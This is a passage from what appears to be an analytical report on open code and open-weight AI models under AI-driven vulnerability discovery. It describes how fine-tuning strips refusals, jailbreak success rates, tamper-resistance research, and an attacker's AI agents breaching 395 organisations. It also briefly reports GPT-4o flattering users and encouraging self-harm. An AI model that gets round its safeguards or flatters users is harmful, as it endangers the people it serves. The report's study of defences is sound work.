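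Volunteers also have to deal with reports that are wrong. Mozilla recalls that until a few months earlier, open-source developers knew AI-written security reports mainly as a nuisance. Anyone could ask a model to find a "problem" with almost no effort, while a maintainer needed hours to establish that there wasn't one. Pennarun described the same imbalance with proposed code changes, where people who have never programmed send in patches they don't understand and a maintainer with a hundred of these has no time to read them. He suggested having AI review the patches first and return the bad ones to their senders, but acknowledged that few maintainers had found the time to set this up. Even Discourse, which has paid staff, suspended cash rewards for reported flaws because AI was finding so many that the company could no longer judge fairly who deserved payment.

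This burden is a better reason to restrict outside contributions, as SQLite's developers do, or to pay maintainers than to hide code. Closing a repository would mean fewer bad reports, but it would also leave the same few people to find and fix the real flaws.

### When one flaw is enough

Long before AI could search for flaws, Anderson observed that an attacker needs only one while a defender has to find them all. Cheap scanning helps both sides but doesn't remove that imbalance. The two-scanner example can show how much a company might gain by hiding its code.

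Suppose 120 flaws remain, an attacker's scanner has a 20% chance of finding each one, and 5% of the flaws it finds lead to a successful attack, since most programs have further layers of defence. Each flaw then gives the attacker a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of the 120 leads to a successful attack is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%.

If hiding the code makes the attacker 60% less likely to find each flaw, close to the best result Tian and colleagues achieved, the chance per flaw falls to 0.4% and the overall risk to 38%. If the company leaves its code public and keeps scanning until only 10 flaws remain, the risk falls to 10%. If it hides the code and also scans until only 10 flaws remain, the risk is 4%.

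These invented figures support a modest version of Cal.com's argument, which Discourse's reply doesn't refute. Thorough scanning helps more than secrecy does, but a company that scans thoroughly can reduce its risk further by keeping its code private.

However, we get 4% only if we assume that the company loses nothing by shutting outsiders out. Of the 423 bugs that Mozilla fixed in April, 41, or about a tenth, came from outside reports. Suppose the company in the example would have fixed 190 flaws with its code public, but misses a tenth of those, 19, once the code is hidden. It then has 29 flaws left instead of 10, and its risk is 11%, slightly worse than the 10% with public code.

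The comparison therefore depends on how many capable people would examine the code and report what they find. Firefox attracts many such people, though some of them might have found their bugs without the source. A small company whose code few outsiders study has less to lose by closing it.

### The race after a fix

A public fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and users remain exposed during the patch gap, the time between when the fix becomes visible and when it is installed on their machines.

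Attackers used to need much of that time themselves. Anthropic points out that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. The security firm Mandiant found in a 2020 analysis that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

AI can now turn a published fix into a working exploit within hours. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview past fixes for Firefox, and the model produced its first working exploit in less than an hour, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026). The fix had appeared in Firefox's public code 18 days before users could get the repaired version. Results for Windows were similar, although the model had only the compiled files from before and after the fix and some public labels for them. Attackers don't need a restricted model to do this. In *Open-weight AI models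 can exploit the patch gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Lee (2026) used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to build exploits from published fixes for six Firefox releases before those releases had shipped, at roughly $1,000 each.

A similar case occurred outside the laboratory in August 2026, when the maintainer of cohttp, a software library for web servers, publicly posted a proposed security fix. Madhavapeddy (2026) reports in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that attempts to exploit that flaw appeared in his server's logs within minutes. He then found that his AI agents could locate the flaw from a rough description, without seeing the fix.

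AI bug-finding undermines the usual embargo, in which developers repair a flaw privately and warn affected users before announcing it, because even a vague warning may now be enough for an attacker to find the flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison's conclusion that open-source projects need new procedures.

How much closed code helps in this race depends mainly on how the software reaches its users. An attacker's window is the patch gap minus the time needed to build an exploit. If an attacker with AI needs one hour to build an exploit with the source code and five without it, closing the code shortens that window by up to four hours.

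A hosted service can update its own servers quickly. Discourse says it can repair every site it hosts within hours. For example, if the update takes three hours and Discourse publishes the fix when it starts, its customers are exposed for two hours. If it publishes the fix after updating the servers, they aren't exposed. Customers of a closed service aren't exposed either, because outsiders never see the fix.

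Software that customers install themselves is much slower to repair. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. An attacker's four-hour head start hardly matters over 87 days, or 2,088 hours. The table compares this with the period before AI, assuming that an exploit then took 10 days to build with the source and 50 without it. It also includes a browser whose fixes become public 18 days before release and whose users update within two days of release.

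| Situation | Hours exposed, open code | Hours exposed, closed code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hosted service publishes the fix, then takes 3 hours to update | 2 | 0 |
| Hosted service updates first, then publishes | 0 | 0 |
| Customers install after 87 days, attacker without AI | 1,848 | 888 |
| Customers install after 87 days, attacker with AI | 2,087 | 2,083 |
| Browser fix public 18 days early, attacker with AI | 479 | 43 |

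Before AI, closed code cut the exposure of customers who were slow to update by more than half. Now it makes almost no difference to them, because attackers can work from the compiled files within hours. The browser's users would benefit much more from closed code, but nearly all of that benefit comes from the 18 days between publishing the fix and shipping it. The developers could achieve much the same by shortening that delay.

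The patch gap was therefore a weak reason for Cal.com to close its code. The company could have protected customers of its hosted service by updating its servers before publishing each fix. People who ran their own copies were in more danger, but those are the people Cal.com now directs to Cal.diy or the paid product.

Customers who are slow to install updates face a real threat. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, describe an attack that the security firm GreyNoise investigated. In late August 2026, one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program that organisations install on their own servers. The agents broke into 395 organisations, about half of them schools, in 48 countries, using two flaws that had become public four days earlier. A school that installed updates once a month would probably have been too late.

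Splitting the product has created another kind of patch gap for Cal.com. Cal.diy and the commercial version share older code, so a fix that volunteers publish for Cal.diy could reveal a flaw in the paid product. On 20 July 2026, the public database OSV listed a vulnerability in Cal.diy, up to version 6.2.0, that attackers could use to redirect visitors from a trusted address to a fraudulent site. The entry, *cal.diy 6.2.0 Conferencing OAuth Callback Open Redirect via Unsigned State* (2026), doesn't indicate whether the commercial version had the same flaw. It is also poor evidence about the decision to close the code, because Cal.com can fix flaws in its hosted product without announcing them.

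### The health service withdraws its code

Weeks after Cal.com's announcement, NHS England, which runs the English health service, also told its teams to make their public repositories private unless they obtained an exception. Neowin's *Is this the end* reports that the internal memo set a deadline of 11 May 2026 and cited AI models' ability to take in and reason about large amounts of code. According to OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026), the order followed vulnerability reports that NHS England had received through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview.

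Terence Eden, who had helped write the health service's open-source policies, argued in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) that it was too late to hide the code because others had already copied it, and that AI could examine compiled programs and websites anyway. He was right about the copies, since by August a volunteer was maintaining a public archive of repositories that British government bodies had withdrawn. List examined the archive in *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (2026) and found mostly website code, scripts for statistical reports and other minor items.

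But an archived copy goes out of date if NHS England rewrites the system after closing the code. Attackers can't read the new parts, which are likely to contain the most bugs. Closing the code does least for a system that nobody is changing, because the old copy stays accurate and any flaws stay unfixed. It also does little for scripts that only calculate statistics on an internal machine, because outsiders have no running service to attack.

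The British government's digital specialists disagreed with the closure. On 14 May the Government Digital Service and the science ministry published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which advises departments to keep code open by default. They accept that source code helps attackers work faster and that AI may increase this advantage, but they judge that it usually matters much less than having unpatched flaws. They say a department that wants to close code should write down who the attacker is, what the attacker would gain from publication, and how harm would realistically follow, and should review the decision periodically. It should not keep code private to make up for having nobody to maintain a system. OpenSSF, an industry group that works on open-source security, complained that NHS England had published no such analysis.

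The advice didn't change what NHS England was doing. In *Public code does not stay public by itself*, Näder (2026) counted at least 152 more repositories that disappeared from four NHS-related organisations between the start of September and late November. About a third of the organisations' repositories had disappeared since May. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for governments to publish their code. His count doesn't show why each repository disappeared.

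In September, by contrast, the housing ministry published the code of the system it uses to manage data for Homes for Ukraine, a scheme that finds British hosts for refugees. Stevens (2026), in *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source*, admitted that letting everyone see the team's mistakes was daunting, but expected other public bodies to save money by reusing the work. The ministry still lets teams keep some code private for security reasons.

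## Why can published model weights not be controlled?

A downloaded copy of an AI model keeps every ability it had on the day of the download, and the developer can't weaken it, though defenders may get better at resisting attacks that use it. Old copies of NHS England's code, by contrast, go out of date as staff rewrite the running system.

A flaw in a program endangers the people who run it, so they have a reason to install the patch. But when the worry is misuse of a model, the person running it is the attacker, who can ignore a safer version and keep the old one. There may also be nothing to repair, because a model can be misused without having a flaw.

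In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working.

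### What a provider can control

The table compares the controls that a provider has over a closed model with what is left of each after publication.

| Control | Closed model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening requests and answers | Filters run on the provider's servers | The user can switch the filters off |
| Watching for misuse | The provider can see requests and check who its customers are | The developer sees nothing |
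| Closing accounts | The provider can cut off an abuser, who may open another account | There is no account to close |
| Updating safeguards | A change reaches every user at once | A change reaches only people who choose to download it |
| Withdrawing the model | Access ends for everyone | Official downloads end, but people can keep and share their copies |
| Training the model to refuse | Works until someone finds a way round it | Works until someone finds a way round it or trains it away |
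| Leaving dangerous knowledge out | The model lacks the knowledge unless someone supplies it | The same, but the user can also try to train it back in |

Only the last two remain after publication, because they are in the weights. A developer can also forbid misuse in the licence, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt in *Beyond the Binary* that this achieves much, citing allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

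Companies that host open models keep some control. The largest models need so much hardware that many people will rent access from a host, which can screen requests and close accounts as the maker of a closed model can. A determined abuser can look for a less careful host or rent bare machines instead, and a small model runs on a single computer without a host.

A provider also has to use the controls it has. British and American government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. They published this four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The public versions of the American closed models in the comparison have extra safeguards, which the testers had disabled to measure the models' full abilities.

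Casper and colleagues also examine two ways of publishing most of a model while keeping some control, though neither is an open-weight release in the usual sense. A developer could keep some of the layers on a server, so that nobody else can run the whole model alone. This slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how easily outsiders could reconstruct the missing layers. The developer could instead encrypt the published weights so that they work only on inputs it has also encrypted. Existing methods can do this only for models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size.

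### Why fine-tuning removes refusals

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a huge collection of text. The developer then trains it on far fewer examples to answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites an argument by Jain and colleagues that this later training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. A model trained to refuse requests for help attacking a web server still contains knowledge about web servers.

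Fine-tuning can undo that response with little data, because it doesn't need to teach the model anything about web servers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 worth of computing, and another team needed only about 100 examples.

Most people who want an unrestricted model don't even need to do this work, because they can download one that someone else has already altered. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that thousands of models with their safeguards removed are available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hundreds of them are versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

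### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, for example by training the model to withstand simulated attacks. In a related method called unlearning, they try to erase dangerous knowledge from the model.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such defences work. The researchers took 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences, and tried nine kinds of tampering on each, usually with 40 different settings. An automatic grader then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly they complied.

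Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth, because clumsy tampering can produce a model that complies with every request but is no longer much use. When they maximised harmful answers without this limit, one model's general-knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%. With the limit, they still got every model above 0.74 on the harmfulness scale. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

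The most successful of the five defended models used a method called TAR, and its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before anyone had tampered with it, its general-knowledge score was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers, so few customers would choose such a model.

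Some defences did work against a much weaker attack. One called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of a tampered model from 0.56 to 0.07, but it failed against the full-strength attack. Differences in attack strength may partly explain a pattern that Casper and colleagues noticed. Inventors of defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while independent testers have found no defence that holds for more than several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has seen a small batch of examples. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples.

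### Leaving the knowledge out

If fine-tuning works by uncovering knowledge that the model already has, a developer might do better to prevent the model from acquiring that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

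Reading hundreds of millions of documents carefully would cost too much, so the filtering had two stages. A simple program looked for words from a list of technical terms, and any document with at least two of them went to a small AI classifier, which decided whether to remove it. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8% of the main collection.

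The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from scientific papers on the missing subjects. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still had less knowledge of these subjects than the ordinary model. They resisted more than ten times as much tampering as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid the defences added after training.

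The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or about $100 at an illustrative rental price of $3 per chip per hour. Its 300 million tokens were less than 0.1% of the 550 billion used to train the models. The experiment therefore shows that a cheap attack fails, but not how much an attacker would have to spend to succeed. The University of Oxford (2025) quoted Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. According to the study itself, which is more cautious, other attacks would probably do better.

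A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, stopped this. But no combination of defences held when someone both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

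How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model. But a model might explain the paper to a novice or connect it with other papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices, and suggest that a model without the relevant knowledge may also search less well. They know of no test of this in large models.

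Filtering seems to work for detailed scientific knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing offensive text. It is harder still when the dangerous knowledge also makes the model useful. A model that knew nothing about software vulnerabilities would be of little use to criminals, but Mozilla also could not have used it to repair Firefox.

Later studies disagree about how well filtering works by itself. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the removed knowledge took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text after filtering whole documents as after unlearning, but 13 times as much after filtering individual words and phrases.

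In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also interrupted pretraining at intervals with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. Restoring a 1-billion-parameter model's medical knowledge then took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone.

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms from its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes can improve some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody knows how much protection the filtering still provides after fine-tuning.

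### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering gives a developer one model with one set of abilities. To serve virus researchers as well as the public, the developer would have to train a second model, which is very expensive. In July 2026 researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic published a possible alternative called GRAM in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model. When the model trains on ordinary text, its general weights update as usual. When it trains on virology, the virology modules always update, but the general weights are frozen some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Much of the model's knowledge of virology therefore collects in the virology modules, which the developer can delete.

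The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Because each module can be kept or deleted, one training run produces 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module removed its knowledge about as well as filtering did, and general performance hardly suffered. Tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters gave the same result.

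Roland and colleagues measure what is left with a compute ratio, which compares the altered model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. A ratio of 0.6 for virology means the altered model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. A model can predict many words in a scientific paper from grammar and general knowledge, so this ratio does not mean the altered model knows 60% as much virology.

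GRAM did best when the researchers labelled only half the training text by subject. Its ratio for deleted subjects was then 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower means more thorough removal). Filtering leaves unlabelled virology in the ordinary text, so the whole model learns it. With GRAM, the virology module seems to absorb much of this unlabelled text once it has begun to specialise. This could be a large practical advantage, because *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labelling huge collections of text accurately as a critical difficulty for filtering.

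For an open release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights, because anyone could turn a switched-off module back on. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for customers it had vetted. Amodei called this research promising in Anthropic's July statement. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that no Claude model uses GRAM and that the company is not sure any ever will.

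The test of whether attackers could restore the deleted knowledge was also mild. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They measured how well the models predicted text, not how well the models performed real tasks, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

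Bengio and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models "remain immature". A March 2026 review by Casper and colleagues lists 16 unsolved technical problems. They think enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so defences can only increase the amount needed. GRAM and DETER, which are newer than both reviews, do seem to increase it. However, the largest model in any of these filtering and modular experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, about a four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3. Developers cannot yet rely on such methods when releasing a model with a seriously dangerous ability, though Özcan and colleagues reasonably argue that it is too early to dismiss them.

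### Closed models fail too

Defenders of open release correctly reply that people also get round the safeguards of closed models, often with just a cleverly worded request, known as a jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues report that, for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers with ten tries could still get harmful behaviour about half the time, although the rate had been falling. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes how Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's trained-in protections using the fine-tuning service that its provider sold to customers.

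A provider that keeps its model's weights private has a chance to notice an attack and respond. Suppose a criminal needs 20 answers from a closed model, its safeguards block half of the requests, and the provider closes the account after 5% of blocked requests. Each request then has a 50% chance of being answered and a 2.5% chance of leading to the account's closure. The chance of getting one answer before the account is closed is 50/52.5, or about 95%, and the chance of getting all 20 is 0.952²⁰, or about 38%.

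If the provider improves its filters to refuse 90% of such requests, the chance of getting all 20 answers falls below 0.1%. Nobody can make that improvement to copies already downloaded. If someone has removed a copy's refusals, the criminal can ask it as often as necessary without being monitored.

These invented figures overstate the provider's advantage over a publisher, because a criminal who can open a new account loses only some time when the old one closes. The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on how carefully the provider checks its customers. A provider that never looks at its logs has little advantage. The advantage also lasts only while the weights stay secret, since a thief who copied them would escape the provider's controls.

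However, a careless provider can become more careful later, whereas a developer can't withdraw weights it has published. A developer that is unsure how dangerous a model is can keep it closed during testing and publish the weights afterwards. Researchers and businesses have to do without the weights in the meantime. For a model with no seriously dangerous abilities, that loss may well outweigh the value of being able to withdraw it.

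## How much does an open release add to what attackers already have?

A developer's inability to withdraw a model matters only if the model makes harm more likely. A criminal gains little from downloading an open model if a search engine, an ordinary hacking program or last year's model would work as well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for estimating marginal risk, which is the additional risk from open models compared with existing technology, closed models or some other reasonable baseline.

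How much an open release adds can depend on what it is compared with. A chatbot that explains how a virus spreads adds a lot if the alternative is a small public library, but almost nothing if the alternative is Wikipedia.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six steps from the way security engineers analyse threats. One of the two cases they worked through was fake sexual images of real people.

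The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. For non-consensual intimate images, the culprits are typically individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who target public figures and people they know. The analyst then assesses the risk that exists without open models. People had been making these images in Photoshop for years, and users of one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 with older software. Next, the analyst looks at existing defences. Websites can take the images down, and the nonprofit Stop NCII coordinates this between platforms, but the software for making them runs on home computers and has spread widely.

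The analyst asks what open models add only in the fourth step. In this case they add a lot, because someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and unskilled people can then use that version. A closed provider can at least try to block such requests. The fifth step is to ask how easily people could build new defences. Kapoor and colleagues saw no realistic way to stop these models spreading, since some of them run on a phone. The authorities and websites could still act against versions made for this purpose and against the images themselves. In the final step, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk in this case.

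Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about using AI to find software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model to find vulnerabilities for malicious purposes. The provider of a closed model would also struggle to spot abuse, because people often look for a flaw in order to fix it. But this judgement dates from February 2024, and they stated that it assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not help attackers more than defenders.

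They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had left some of the steps incomplete. They didn't call those studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models increase the danger. But a missing estimate of marginal risk isn't evidence that the risk is small. The method also isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of a release and any dangers that nobody has thought of.

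### An example with numbers

Suppose 500 criminal groups try to break into small firms through unpatched flaws and demand a ransom. If each group makes 40 attempts a year and existing defences stop 95% of the 20,000 attempts, 1,000 attacks succeed each year.

A developer then releases an open model that halves the work, so each group makes 80 attempts. If defences stay the same, 5% of the 40,000 attempts succeed, and there are 2,000 attacks, 1,000 more than before. But suppose half of the groups would have got similar help anyway, from an older open model or by tricking a closed one. Without the release, 250 groups would have made 80 attempts each and 250 would have made 40 each. That is 30,000 attempts, of which 1,500 would have succeeded. The marginal risk of the release is therefore 500 attacks a year.

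Now suppose that firms start patching faster and stop 96.25% of attempts. With the release, 1,500 attacks succeed, the same number as before without it. This better defence counts in favour of the release only if the release made it possible. If the firms would have patched faster anyway, only 3.75% of 30,000 attempts, or 1,125, would have succeeded without the release, so the release still adds 375 successful attacks.

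The answer is most sensitive to the number of groups that would have had help in any case. With defences at their original level:

| Groups that would have had similar help anyway | Attacks without the release | Attacks with the release | Marginal risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1,100 | 2,000 | 900 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 90% | 1,900 | 2,000 | 100 |

Which row is right depends on what criminals can already get and whether they use it, so even thorough testing of the new model can't determine it.

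### When every release adds a little

Judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available, can miss a large increase across many releases. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that makes possible 7% more attacks than the one before. Each increase looks too small to justify withholding the model, but after the tenth release, 1,000 attacks a year have become about 1,970 (1,000 × 1.07¹⁰).

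All ten developers have calculated correctly, since withholding a model prevents little if a nearly equal one is already on the internet. But each comparison counts all the earlier releases as part of what attackers already have. A government choosing a rule for every developer should therefore also compare the latest model with a fixed point, such as what attackers could do before any open model was good at the task. The growth may not continue, because attackers may run short of easy targets or defences may improve.

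OpenAI acknowledged the problem in the study it published in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) relied mainly on marginal risk but warned that developers should also consider absolute risk. Otherwise, a series of releases could bring open models to a high or critical level of danger without any single release being a clear jump.

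### OpenAI attacks its own model

Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that this describes the model as released, and an attacker can change it. So before releasing gpt-oss, they modified it as they thought a capable attacker would. They assumed this attacker had technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

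They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while answering difficult questions, and to find errors that another OpenAI model had planted in laboratory instructions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player finds a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately weak system.

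Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit, ran further tests and found that it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, one of the best open models of the time, with web browsing.

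The cyber training achieved little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model has to link several steps into a full attack, every model scored zero unless it got hints. Most failures came from mistakes unrelated to security, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker might manage that many tries on a private copy of source code, but would probably attract attention on someone else's live system.

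OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that the model might add a little to the biological capabilities available to the public but did not substantially advance the frontier.

Two choices of comparison affect that conclusion in opposite directions. OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same malicious training, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But in biology it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, assuming that a skilled attacker can get past a closed model's safeguards. If those safeguards do stop many people, a release adds more than this comparison suggests. The evidence on jailbreaks in the previous section doesn't support the view that safeguards stop everyone or the view that they stop no one.

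The study may also have missed what a better-prepared attacker could do, because its training sets were small, its tools were simple, and none of its practice puzzles involved real zero-day vulnerabilities. Most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. OpenAI was also judging its own product, though its method was a harder test than counting refusals.

### Novices in a laboratory

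Answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They added that information might not be the main obstacle.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence about novices than any question-and-answer test because it includes practical problems, such as clumsy handling and contaminated samples, that a written answer leaves out.

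A trial of this size could still miss a large effect. Suppose half of the 153 novices had AI help, and that help doubled the share who finish the tasks from 10% to 20%. With about 76 people in each group, chance variation is so large that the trial would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time. A result of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with an effect that would matter if thousands of people tried.

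The trial also can't show what later models do. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High risk in biology, and Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach that level if AI capabilities kept growing at a similar pace. Hong and colleagues didn't study trained biologists either, who make fewer of the mistakes that stop novices and may be able to use advice that novices can't.

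### The cyber evidence of 2026

The August 2025 findings on cybersecurity went out of date within a year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the first of the relevant public tests in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

AISI gave each model 70 tasks, ranging from some suited to a technically minded beginner to others requiring ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. One had about 20 machines and took 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled. On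 average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2.

The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. AISI trusts the network results less, because it has only a few such networks and a model might stall because it plans poorly over long tasks, rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a good score doesn't mean that a model could take over a well-guarded company's network.

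In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also put the model's cyber abilities at about the level of Opus 4.6.

AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would soon match the much larger jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. The answer came on 14 August, when Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM series, announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners.

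ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets towards a working exploit, it scored 54.4%, more than twice its predecessor's score.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3, which built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, while Anthropic's own Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. Blanco (2026) repeats these figures in *GLM-5.3*. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic had an interest in finding a competitor's model both powerful and poorly protected, and it had withheld Mythos Preview from the public on the grounds that such abilities would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

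There are good reasons to believe this result despite Anthropic's interest. Z.ai, whose interests are nearly opposite, also ranked its model beside Anthropic's best. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, that CAISI, which sells no models, published its own assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable of writing exploits as the previous model, according to a news report in 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

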